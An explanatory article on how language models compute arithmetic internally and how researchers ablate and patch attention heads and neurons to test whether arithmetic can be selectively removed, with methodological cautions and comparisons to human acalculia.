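# Ablating the Attention Heads and Neurons That Do Arithmetic in Language Models

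## Background: how a language model does a sum, and what ablation means

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Nobody programs the rules of arithmetic into it, yet a model of moderate size will continue "226 − 68 =" with 158 and get most such sums right. Since about 2023, researchers have been working out which parts of the network do arithmetic. They then switch those parts off, which they call ablation, and look at what fails. The experiments bear on whether a developer can remove one narrow ability from a model and leave the rest working. The models in these studies are small by present standards, with roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and all of them are open, because the work requires access to a model's internals.

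### One sum, from prompt to answer

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses "226 − 68 =" as its running example in Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, the units in which it reads and writes. A token can be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and in Llama 3 every whole number up to about 1,000 is a single token. The prompt is therefore four tokens long (226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign), and the answer, 158, is one token.

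So the model has a single pass through its layers to get from the four tokens to 158, and it cannot write down intermediate steps such as a borrowed ten. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) call this "mental math" in *All for One*. They left out Qwen and Gemma, two other families of open models, because those models split numbers into single digits and the paper's methods could not yet handle numbers of several tokens.

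Inside the model each token is a vector, which in Llama-3-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vector goes through 32 layers, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, the vector at a given token after the last layer is

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{l}\Big(\sum_{h} a_{l,h} + m_l\Big)$$

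where $x_0$ is the vector the token started with, $a_{l,h}$ is what attention head $h$ in layer $l$ added, and $m_l$ is what that layer's feed-forward part added. The stream itself does no computing. Every component reads from it and writes back to it by adding.

An attention head moves information between tokens by reading the residual stream at earlier tokens and adding a transformed copy to the stream at the current one. One set of weights determines which tokens the head reads from, and another determines what it copies. Llama-3-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all.

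The feed-forward part (which most papers call the MLP, for multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. It has about 14,000 neurons per layer in Llama-3-8B. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the incoming vector with an activation $h_n$ and adds a fixed vector $v_n$ to the stream in proportion, so that $m_l = \sum_n h_n v_n$. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in layer 24 that fires strongly on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. It fires on 226 − 68, and its fixed vector raises the scores of numbers in that range. Such a neuron cannot by itself separate the correct answer, 158, from 157, so many other neurons have to contribute to the scores too.

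After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. If 158 has the highest probability, the model answers 158.

Only the vector at the equals sign produces that answer, and it starts with no information about 226, 68 or the minus sign. Heads in the middle layers move information about the operands (the two numbers) and the operator (the sign) there. Later feed-forward layers, acting only at the equals sign, then raise the probability of the answer. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) described this process, mainly in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. Later work found the same general pattern in Llama 3. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) found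 it in GPT-NeoX-20B too, but not in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model that can hardly add.

### Four things a model can do with numbers

A prompt with numbers in it can require quite different abilities, and it is easy to mistake a failure of one for a failure of another.

| Ability | Example prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating | 226 − 68 = | 158 |
| Understanding a word problem | A shop has 226 lamps and sells 68. Write the expression for the number left. | 226 − 68 |
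| Handling numbers in other ways | Which is larger, 226 or 68? | 226 |
| Writing out steps | Work out 226 − 68 step by step. | 226 − 60 = 166; 166 − 8 = 158 |

Arithmetic here means computing the result of adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing given numbers, not merely reading a sum. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, gave five models expressions such as "2 * 1 + 3" and asked for either the answer or the expression spelled out in words. The models used noticeably different sets of connections for these two tasks, even though the expression was identical. They used fairly similar sets to calculate from digits and from number words.

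Solving a word problem requires setting up the right expression as well as calculating its value. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured these two abilities separately in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* In one of their problems, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. They asked models for the pay in dollars, for the expression 12 × (50/60), or for the value of that expression when it was given. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, answering without written steps, produced correct expressions more often than correct values. So when a model gets a word problem wrong, it may well have set the problem up correctly and then miscalculated.

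Mamidanna and colleagues stripped down Llama-3-8B so that only two layers pass information about the particular numbers between tokens. The stripped-down model kept all of the full model's correct answers to prompts of the form "The sum of A and B is", but only 0.5% of them when the same addition was posed as a story about John's and Jane's cookies.

Comparing numbers, counting, working with dates and finding the right figure in a paragraph need not rely on the same mechanisms as calculation. Stolfo and colleagues compared two-number sums in GPT-J with prompts that state two quantities and ask for one of them back. By their measure, the later feed-forward layers at the last token accounted for 40.2% of the feed-forward effect on sums and 8.7% on retrieval. In people, too, brain disease can impair some number abilities more than others. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders*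 reviews a comparison of 14 people with one form of progressive aphasia and 28 healthy controls. The patients were most impaired at calculation, while their ability to compare magnitudes was relatively intact.

When a model writes out its steps, each token becomes input for the next, so it can split 226 − 68 into easier sums, each with its own passes through the layers. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, written steps raised accuracy on calculation by 58.7 percentage points, averaged over four models. They raised accuracy on setting up problems, with letters in place of numbers, by only 6.7 points. Written steps complicate attempts to remove arithmetic, because a model that can no longer subtract in one pass may still reach 158 by working through the easier sums.

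### Ablation, circuits and selective loss

Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can ablate a component by deleting its term, or replacing it with something uninformative such as its average over many prompts, and letting the rest of the model run. Activation patching, a closely related method, swaps in a component's activity from another prompt. Nikankin and colleagues ran "21 + 17 =", saved what each component did, and inserted one component's activity at a time into a run on "226 − 68 =". If the probability shifts from 158 towards 38, that component matters to the calculation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of such methods, reserves patching for tracing how components affect one another and ablation for measuring how much each one matters.

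A circuit is a subset of components or connections that together account for most of a model's behaviour on a task. To check a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure its faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that survives. Nikankin and colleagues compute it as

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

where $NL$ is the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any token, $c$ is the circuit alone, $M$ the whole model, and $\emptyset$ the model with every component ablated. Their arithmetic circuit for Llama-3-8B reached 0.96 on average over the four operations. Mamidanna and colleagues use the same word for a stricter quantity, the fraction of the full model's correct answers that the circuit also gets right, so figures from the two papers are not on one scale.

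High faithfulness means that a circuit is sufficient for the task, but not that the model needs it. If two groups of neurons could each do subtraction on their own, either group would be a faithful circuit, and the model could still subtract after just one was ablated. The relevant test for removing a skill is therefore to ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model running.

A collapse in arithmetic proves little by itself, since enough damage anywhere will ruin a model. Researchers hope to see selective loss, which is a large drop on the target skill with no more damage to other skills than a control ablation causes. The control ablates the same number of components, chosen at random. Suppose that ablating 20 heads cuts subtraction accuracy from 95% to 10% and lowers the score on a reading test by 3 points. The loss is selective if ablating 20 random heads also lowers the reading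 score by about 3 points but barely affects subtraction. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) takes a broader approach, ablating the circuit for one task and recording the drop in accuracy on each of the others.

Neurologists face a similar problem when a patient fails at sums. *Cognitive Rehabilitation of Acquired Calculation Disturbances* credits Berger with distinguishing primary acalculia, in which brain damage has destroyed the ability to calculate, from secondary acalculia, in which the patient fails because of trouble with language, attention or reading. An ablated model can also fail at sums for reasons other than losing the ability to calculate. It may have stopped picking up the digits or stopped answering with a number, and its score on a list of sums will look the same as if it could no longer calculate.

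### Dissociation: patients who lost grammar and kept arithmetic

A single dissociation occurs when damage to one part of a brain or a model impairs ability X but spares ability Y. It suggests that X and Y are separate, but X may simply be harder, so that any damage shows there first. Arithmetic is an obvious candidate for this explanation, since one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. A double dissociation adds a second lesion that impairs Y but spares X, and difficulty alone cannot explain both results. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in 1955.

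*Agrammatic but numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005) reports one half of such a pair for language and arithmetic. Its subjects were three men in their fifties with large left-hemisphere lesions and severely damaged grammar. When asked to match sentences such as "The man killed the lion" and "The lion killed the man" to the right picture, they scored between 32 and 49 out of 100, where guessing gives 50. Yet each of them got 19 of 20 subtractions right. They also scored 35 to 40 out of 40 on pairs such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59, where the order of the numbers changes the answer, as word order changes the meaning of the lion sentences.

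The men's arithmetic was not perfectly preserved. One of them, a former university professor with advanced mathematical training, solved only 13 of 20 multiplications and 11 of 20 divisions. All three worked in digits and could write down intermediate steps, so the study concerns calculation on paper rather than in a single pass. It also leaves open whether arithmetic has its own mechanisms for processing structure or shares some with language and accesses them by another route. Still, it rules out the idea that an adult must translate a sum into grammatical language to solve it, and Kisako and colleagues cite it as a reason to look for the same separation in language models.

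### A skill is not a fact

Much of the interest in arithmetic comes from the difference between knowing a fact and being able to do something. That Paris is the capital of France is a single stored association. Stolfo and colleagues found that such facts depend mainly on early feed-forward layers at the token that names the subject, here "Paris", while sums depend on late layers at the last token. Deleting the fact means removing that one association, however the prompt is worded.

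A subtraction procedure, by contrast, has to work on pairs of numbers that never came up in training. Whole numbers up to 1,000 give about a million ordered pairs, and a model that has lost the procedure fails on all of them, including the ones no experimenter tried. Varley and colleagues' patients were faster when they could remember the answers, but they could still calculate when they couldn't. On the 13, 15 and 18 times tables, which they had never learned by heart, they got 32 to 36 answers out of 36 right and took 313 to 967 seconds. The 2, 5 and 10 times tables took them 74 to 158 seconds. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition*, a review, reports double dissociations between arithmetic facts and arithmetic procedures: some patients with brain damage lose the facts and keep the procedures, and others show the reverse. It also describes a patient who was very bad at recalling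 arithmetic facts but excellent at deriving answers from facts already known.

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that their models do arithmetic with many small rules rather than a general algorithm or memorised sums. Each rule covers a limited set of cases, like the neuron for results between 150 and 180. If that is right, deleting a few rules should make a model fail on some sums but not all.

Arithmetic is convenient for ablation studies because every sum has exactly one right answer, so no one has to judge the quality of a reply, and a short program can generate unlimited new problems. Baeumel and colleagues made 500 problems for each of their data sets and set the difficulty through the size of the numbers. But an answer with one wrong digit counts as a complete failure, whereas changing one word of an essay usually does little harm. Arithmetic may therefore be easier to disable than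 the less exact skills that a developer would more likely want to remove.

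## Setting up the test: prompts, controls and ways to switch a component off

To find the components that do arithmetic, most researchers use prompts with two numbers, one operator and an answer that fits in a single token. Nikankin and colleagues drew 100 such prompts per operation to find their circuit and another 100 to evaluate it. In both sets, they kept only prompts that the intact model completed correctly. They needed the second set because some components will look important on the first purely by chance.

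### What the choice of prompts hides

When the answer is one token, the experimenter can read its probability directly, but this requirement limits the range of problems. In Llama 3, the operands and the result must lie between 0 and 1,000, which excludes negative results, sums above 1,000 and most multiplications. For a product to stay in that range, at least one factor must be 31 or less, so a problem like 47 × 63 is excluded. Nikankin and colleagues also warn that results might differ for models that process numbers digit by digit.

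Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, worked mainly with LLaMA2-7B. They also tested some longer numbers, but for those they recorded only the next token. After "281 + 135 =", the intact model continues with 4, the first digit of 416. This test would miss an error in the 1 or the 6 if the model got the 4 right.

The wording of the prompts can also affect which components a test finds. Zhang and colleagues built 10,000 addition prompts from 36 sentence templates. Stolfo and colleagues used six templates, with numbers up to 300, and put two solved examples before each question. Nikankin and colleagues used bare digits and symbols with no examples, because components that only process the examples could otherwise end up in the circuit. The resulting circuit has fewer irrelevant components but may handle only prompts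 in that format.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, posed the same calculations to three Llama 3 models as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. Of 2,520 multiplications, the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, got 21.0% right as symbols, 48.2% as word problems and 73.3% as code.

Keeping only the items that the model gets right makes sense, because nobody can trace how a model reaches a correct answer that it doesn't reach. But given those percentages, a circuit for symbolic multiplication in Llama-3.2-1B describes only the fifth of problems that the model can already do. The filter also sets accuracy at 100% before the experiment begins, so an ablation can only lower it, and nobody would see if the ablation corrected some wrong answers.

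### Counterfactual prompts

To measure what a component contributes, researchers need to compare the original prompt with a counterfactual prompt, which is similar but differs in whatever they want to study. This difference largely determines which components they find.

Zhang and colleagues replaced "42 plus 34 is equal to" with "42 nothing 34 is equal to", which keeps the numbers and the rest of the sentence but removes the calculation. Nikankin and colleagues instead paired each arithmetic problem with one that has a different answer, such as "226 − 68 =" with "21 + 17 =".

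A component that copies the first number to the last token, whatever the prompt is about, would do much the same on "42 plus 34" as on "42 nothing 34", so the "nothing" design would measure almost no effect from it. Swapping in a different arithmetic problem would detect it, because it would then copy 21 instead of 226. Another component might only register that the prompt is an arithmetic problem and that the answer should therefore be a number. It would do the same on 226 − 68 as on 21 + 17, so only the "nothing" design could detect it.

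Other prompt pairs make finer distinctions by changing one operand slightly, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026).

| Original | Counterfactual | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 42 plus 34 is equal to | 42 nothing 34 is equal to | Both numbers and the sentence |
| 226 − 68 = | 21 + 17 = | The format |
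| What is the sum of 11 and 7? | What is the product of 11 and 7? | Both numbers |
| What is the sum of 25 and 7? | What is the sum of 14 and 18? | The operator and the answer, 32 |
| 86 + 15 | 86 + 16 | The operator, one number and the rough size of the answer |

The pair that shares the answer 32 comes from Stolfo and colleagues, who used it to distinguish components that carry the operands from those that produce the result. In GPT-J, the feed-forward layers around layer 20 had a large effect when the answer changed and a far smaller one when it stayed at 32. The attention layers showed no such difference, as expected if they carry operands. Changing the sum without holding the answer fixed can't separate the two roles, because the operands and the answer change together.

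The last pair in the table probably favours components that determine the final digit. A neuron that fires on every result between 90 and 120 would respond almost identically to 101 and 102, so it would score low on this pair even if the model relied on it.

### Activation patching

Activation patching inserts a component's activity on "21 + 17 =" into a run on "226 − 68 =". The experimenter overwrites the output of one head or feed-forward layer at one token, runs the later layers on the result, and records how far the probabilities of the two answers, 158 and 38, have moved from those in an undisturbed run. The experimenter repeats this for every other component and averages over many pairs of prompts.

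Nikankin and colleagues score each component with a formula that they took from Stolfo and colleagues. It averages the rise of the wrong answer and the fall of the right one:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{\text{after}} - w_{\text{before}}}{w_{\text{before}}} + \frac{c_{\text{before}} - c_{\text{after}}}{c_{\text{after}}}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the probability of the correct answer (158) and $w$ is the probability of the wrong answer, which is correct for the counterfactual prompt (38). Both are measured before and after patching. Suppose that patching a head lowers the probability of 158 from 0.80 to 0.40 and raises the probability of 38 from 0.02 to 0.10. The first fraction is 0.08/0.02 = 4, the second is 0.40/0.40 = 1, and the effect is 2.5.

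Both fractions are relative changes, which can mislead when a probability starts very small. Suppose another head raises 38 from 0.001 to 0.011 and lowers 158 only from 0.80 to 0.79. Its effect is about 5, twice that of the first head, although it hardly changes what the model would answer. Stolfo and colleagues repeated their measurements with differences in log-probability and reached the same conclusions, so this problem doesn't seem to have distorted their results.

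Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, which is manageable for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3-8B but slow for its roughly 450,000 neurons. Naganna and colleagues therefore began with attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all neurons at once. It multiplies the difference in each neuron's activation between the two prompts by the gradient, which is the rate at which the outcome changes as that activation changes. They then used exact patching on the 2,000 most promising neurons in each layer and kept the top 200.

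The shortcut assumes the effect is linear, and it fails where the gradient is near zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares two improved versions of it on the same tasks. On average, only 23% of the heads and feed-forward layers that were in at least one version's circuit for a task were in both. The "arithmetic components" found with such a shortcut are therefore best treated as candidates for ablation.

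### Path patching

In activation patching, later layers react to the change. Path patching prevents this, so the experimenter can measure a component's effect along a single route. Zhang and colleagues save the outputs on both prompts, replace one component's output with its counterfactual version, and hold every other head and feed-forward layer at its original value. Any change in the answer must then come from what that component writes directly to the final vector. They measure the effect as the relative change in the correct token's score, so a fall from 20 to 18 is an effect of −10%. They count a head as a key head if patching it lowers the score by more than 5%.

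A head may deliver 226 to the equals sign for later feed-forward layers to use. When path patching freezes those layers, they can't respond to the missing number, so the method credits the head only with its direct effect on the answer. This form of path patching can therefore underrate the heads that matter most in the accepted account of how models add. Zhang and colleagues also ablated the heads they had found and measured accuracy, which is the more convincing test.

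### Working out faithfulness

Patching ranks components one at a time. Faithfulness shows whether the top ones are enough together. Suppose that $NL$, the correct answer's score relative to the highest score, is 1.00 in the intact model, 0.40 with every component ablated and 0.94 with only the circuit working. The circuit then closes most of the gap between 0.40 and 1.00:

$$F = \frac{0.94 - 0.40}{1.00 - 0.40} = 0.90$$

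A circuit can have a faithfulness of 0.90 and get every sum wrong. This would happen if every prompt had an $NL$ of 0.94, because that value means that some other token has a higher score than the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues use $NL$ as a proxy for accuracy, but their 0.96 doesn't mean that the circuit solves 96% of the sums.

The score also depends on which parts of the model stay switched on. Naganna and colleagues set their zero point by ablating all heads and neurons, but when they test a circuit of neurons, they leave every head and the first 16 layers working. Those parts may account for some of the resulting score, and a circuit with no neurons might still score above zero. Comparing the circuit with an equal number of random neurons is therefore more informative than the score itself. The shared neurons they identified did consistently better than random ones.

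*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) compares ablation methods on a well-known circuit that picks the right name to complete a sentence. Replacing the ablated parts with their activity on other prompts gave systematically lower faithfulness than replacing them with averages. Some combinations of methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

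Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of reference prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on a different prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds another option, a constant tuned to do as little damage as possible.

Suppose a unit's output ranges from 4 to 6, depending on the sum, with a mean of 5. Only the variation within that range carries information about the particular sum, but zeroing the unit changes its output by 4 to 6. Mean ablation changes it by at most 1, and resampling by at most 2.

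If a unit outputs roughly 5 on every prompt, the later layers develop during training with that value present. Removing it may make them malfunction, even if the unit gave them almost no information about the sum. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into an average and a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Zeroing can therefore make a component look essential to arithmetic when the model depends only on its average output.

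In *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024), replacing first-layer heads with their mean outputs raised the model's error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, which suggests that their output was nearly constant across inputs. Zeroing also led to larger circuits in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), where a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well when the researchers zeroed the others than when they replaced them with means.

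The effect of mean ablation depends on which prompts are averaged. Nikankin and colleagues averaged over arithmetic prompts, so an ablated component still outputs whatever all arithmetic problems have in common. Zhang and colleagues averaged over the "nothing" prompts, which removes the signal that a calculation is needed. The drawback of resampling is that it can insert wrong information instead of none. For example, if a component should output 6 and resampling replaces this with 4, later layers receive a plausible value from a different problem.

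How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the damage from the two methods and found a correlation of 0.988 or higher in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but just 0.541 in GPT-2. Units in the first group have averages very close to zero, so the two methods do almost the same thing to them, while many of GPT-2's units resemble the invented one above. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, lists the replacement value and the reference prompts among the choices that researchers often leave unstated.

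*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which includes addition among its tasks, also found that the two methods gave similar results. The accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for heads and whole feed-forward layers in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for single neurons. The paper's main conclusions held under both methods. Han and colleagues also got similar results with counterfactual, mean and zero ablation. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the same component of GPT-2 small had the largest effect on recalling facts under either method, though the size of the effect differed.

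Mean ablation is sometimes less useful than zero ablation. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), which studies models that grade other models' replies, reports more variable results with mean ablation than with zeroing. In preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The study used zeroing, and it treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are completely removed.

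For the Llama models used in most arithmetic work, the choice probably won't change which components look important, but it may change how important they look. For GPT-2, it could change both.

A more basic mistake is to switch off something other than the intended head. In GPT-2, each attention layer joins its heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one matrix before adding it to the residual stream. After that multiplication, every number in the output mixes contributions from all the heads, so zeroing "one head's slice" removes part of every head's contribution. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error in existing code and compared it with correct ablation in GPT-2 small. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

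### Temporary ablation and permanent edits

All of these ablations can be temporary, because software can overwrite an activation while the model runs without permanently changing the model. The change can also be limited to one token. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes zero, mean and resample ablation of neurons at only the last prompt token.

A weight edit instead changes the stored parameters, so it applies at every token of every text. If someone sets a neuron's fixed vector to zero in the weights, the neuron stops contributing to poems and dates as well as sums. Temporary ablation at the equals sign can show that a sum depends on the neuron, but it doesn't show what else the neuron does, which anyone who wants to release a model without the arithmetic skill would need to know.

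Weight edits can be partial. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed a random 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights in one matrix at a time, in five models of about a billion parameters each. They got similar results when they set the weights to their average instead. They regard such a lesion as a stress test rather than proof of what the component normally does, because it can put the model in states that did not occur in training.

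*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows mathematically that patching and weight edits can also give different results about which components matter. Suppose two components each add 3 points to the margin by which 158 outscores 38, and the rest of the model subtracts 2, leaving a margin of 4. If either component is deleted, the margin falls to 1 and the model still answers 158. If one is instead patched with its activity on "21 + 17 =", where it shifts the margin 3 points towards 38, the margin becomes 3 − 3 − 2 = −2 and the answer flips. A high patching effect therefore doesn't guarantee that removing the component will remove the skill, even in a model with no backup components that take over after damage.

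### What a claim of selective loss needs

Suppose that an ablation has wrecked a model's subtraction. The control ablation comes first, and it has to match more than the number of components. In Llama-3.2-3B, whole feed-forward layers are about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* A random control would consist mostly of single heads, which are far smaller pieces of the model. The study therefore draws its controls from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and the same number of feed-forward layers. It then computes

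$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy after control ablation} - \text{accuracy after circuit ablation}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

If the intact model scores 90%, the control ablation leaves 84% and the circuit ablation leaves 24%, necessity is the 60-point difference between the two ablations divided by 90, or 0.67. The depth of the control heads can also matter. Huang's five most important heads for copying a word included four from the first two layers of GPT-2, so Huang compared them with random heads from the same layers as well as from the whole model. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of each kind; a single set could be unusually harmless to remove.

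Ablating a set of components can hurt arithmetic more than ablating random ones does, even if the set isn't specific to arithmetic. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a head near the bottom of Llama-3.1-8B whose removal lowered performance on mathematics by 81.3 percentage points. Removing it also lowered performance on general benchmarks by 37.9 points, and the model often just repeated one sentence when given word problems. Compared only with random heads, that head would look highly specialized for arithmetic. One remedy is to ablate the circuits for other tasks as well and check whether this hurts arithmetic just as much. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits across tasks and found, with one of its two search methods, that ablating a task's own heads and feed-forward layers did only 0.7 points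 more damage, on average, than ablating those of another task.

The best comparison tasks use the same input but require no calculation. If a model can no longer subtract 68 from 226 but can still repeat the first number or spell out the expression in words, it is still reading the digits. A general reading test can't show this because it may contain few digits.

Comparison tasks should also be about as hard as the arithmetic problems. Han and colleagues tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, whose average accuracy ranged from 81% on physical reasoning to 85% on language tasks, so no domain started with a large advantage. Tasks with equal accuracy can still differ in how easily ablation disrupts them. A less precise internal state may be enough to answer a multiple-choice question but not to produce a correct three-digit answer, and random guessing among four options is right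 a quarter of the time.

Ablation studies need to report drops in accuracy both in percentage points and relative to the starting accuracy. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, Zhang and colleagues' ablation lowered LLaMA2-7B's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points. The model started at only 34.7%, so it lost 66% of its original accuracy. The same drop from a starting accuracy of 90% would be a loss of about 25%. The relative loss shows this difference, but readers also need the drop in points to see how little accuracy the model had to lose on SVAMP.

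An ablation can't lower a score much if the score is already close to what guessing would give. This floor effect can make a broad loss look selective. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Gemma 2 2B Instruct gets 96% of the additions right but only 57% of the true-or-false logic problems, where guessing gives 50%. An ablation that destroyed both abilities could lower the addition score by 96 points and the logic score by only 7.

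Log-probability can reveal damage that accuracy misses, because the probability of a correct answer can keep falling after the model has stopped giving that answer. In Huang's tests, GPT-2 small copied words with 99.5% accuracy but got 0.0% of sums with numbers up to 20 right, although it still gave the correct sums a typical probability of about 1 in 1,700. Huang ablated the five copying heads one at a time. Removing a head lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. None of 1,000 random sets of heads had as large an average effect. Accuracy on addition couldn't fall any further, so by that measure the heads would have looked specific to copying. But the log-probability of the correct sums also fell, by about 0.27 per head. The gap between the two tasks was at least as large for about 8% of the random sets, and for about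 27% in a larger rerun.

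## Ablating the attention heads that carry the numbers and the operation

The later layers at the equals sign can't subtract 68 from 226 unless attention heads bring both numbers there, so these heads are a natural place to try to stop a model from calculating. Several studies have found that a small share of heads carry most of this information, but they agree less on whether each operation has its own heads.

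### From attention layers to single heads

Stolfo and colleagues patched the output of one whole attention layer at a time in GPT-J and found large effects at the last token in layers 11 to 18 of 28, with a peak at layer 13. When they kept the numbers and changed only the operator, they again found large effects from attention at the last token. The operands and the operator therefore seem to reach the last token by similar routes.

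They then checked whether this pattern was specific to arithmetic. The later feed-forward layers had only 4.2% of the effect on factual questions, compared with 40.2% on sums and 8.7% on retrieving a number from the prompt by the same measure.

In a finer comparison, Stolfo and colleagues ranked the 4,096 coordinates of layer 19's feed-forward output by their effect on each task and compared the top 400. (They call these coordinates neurons, but each one sums contributions from every neuron in the layer.) Two random lists would share 9.8% of their entries. The lists for sums in digits and sums in number words shared 50%, while those for sums and facts shared 9% to 10%. Sums and number retrieval shared 22% to 23%, perhaps only because both tasks end in a number. Ablating the top coordinates for sums would probably also damage retrieval somewhat.

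Stolfo and colleagues treated each attention layer as a block and did not ablate anything. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) later looked at single heads in the same model. Patching 17 of GPT-J's 448 heads had 80% of the effect of patching them all, and patching 20 had 83.9%. Most of the 20 heads carried either the two operands or the finished sum. Only four heads, in layers 15 to 18, handled both the operands and the sum, and the paper concludes that only these four could be helping to compute it. Most of the important heads therefore move numbers around, while the feed-forward layers do the calculation.

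### Operand heads and operator heads

Zhang and colleagues had already found a similarly small group of heads in LLaMA2-7B in 2024. Fewer than 5% of the model's 1,024 heads, or about 50 at most, had a noticeable direct effect on the score of the right answer, and most of these were in layers 12 to 17. Patching head 12.22 (head 22 in layer 12) had the largest effect, lowering the score by 14.0%.

Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly each of these heads attends from the last token to every earlier token. Heads 12.22 and 13.11 attend mainly to the operands. Heads 11.8 and 14.2 attend mainly to the operator, whether it appears as a symbol or as a word such as "plus", "minus" or "times". All four attend little to the rest of the sentence. An operand head may itself contain several more specialized parts. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025)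 split the attention of Llama-3.1-8B into finer units and found that each arithmetic unit fetches only certain operands, following several unrelated rules.

Attention patterns show where a head reads from but not whether the model needs that head, so Zhang and colleagues ablated the heads in order of importance. Accuracy on their sums fell by around 70%, while ablating the same number of random heads changed it by no more than about 2%. Ablating ten heads was enough to lower accuracy by 69%.

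In one of their examples of wrong answers, the prompt says that Danny has 12 bottle caps and finds 53 more. The intact model continues with 6, the first digit of 65, and the ablated model with 5. Another prompt says that a war lasted 5 years "from 1723 to 172", and the ablated model continues with 3 instead of 8. Both wrong digits appear in the prompts, in 53 and 1723. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) reports the same kind of error. It ablated heads chosen for their role in written-out reasoning, and on bare equations the model sometimes just copied an operand. These models apparently still had access to the digits and still predicted that a number should come next. If so, other heads can bring digits to the last token, but the model no longer combines them correctly.

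Zhang and colleagues also report scores on two general tests, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects) and CSQA (a question-answering test). Those scores come from a separate experiment, in which they trained the 32 most important heads further instead of ablating them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 14.6% to 27.4%, while MMLU went from 46.0% to 46.4% and CSQA from 59.8% to 59.6%. These results show that training the heads does little harm to other abilities, but not how ablating them would affect those abilities.

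The only general test after ablation, reported in an appendix, used the humanities part of MMLU. The model scored 42.9% with its key heads and 42.6% without them. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so there was room for a clear drop. The ablated model can evidently still read English and choose an answer. But humanities questions contain few numbers, so the test can't show whether the model can still compare two numbers or find one in a paragraph.

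Zhang and colleagues also asked which heads matter for word problems. They replaced questions such as "Calculate the number of gigabytes still available" with "Describe the location of gigabytes still available" and looked for heads that responded to the difference. Six of the top ten heads for GSM8K word problems were also among the top ten for simple sums. The other four attend mainly to text. For example, head 29.5 attends to full stops and head 19.6 to "GB".

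| Heads ablated in LLaMA2-7B | Loss on simple sums | Loss on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The six that both lists share | 56% | 52% |
| The four on the GSM8K list only | 2% | 26% |

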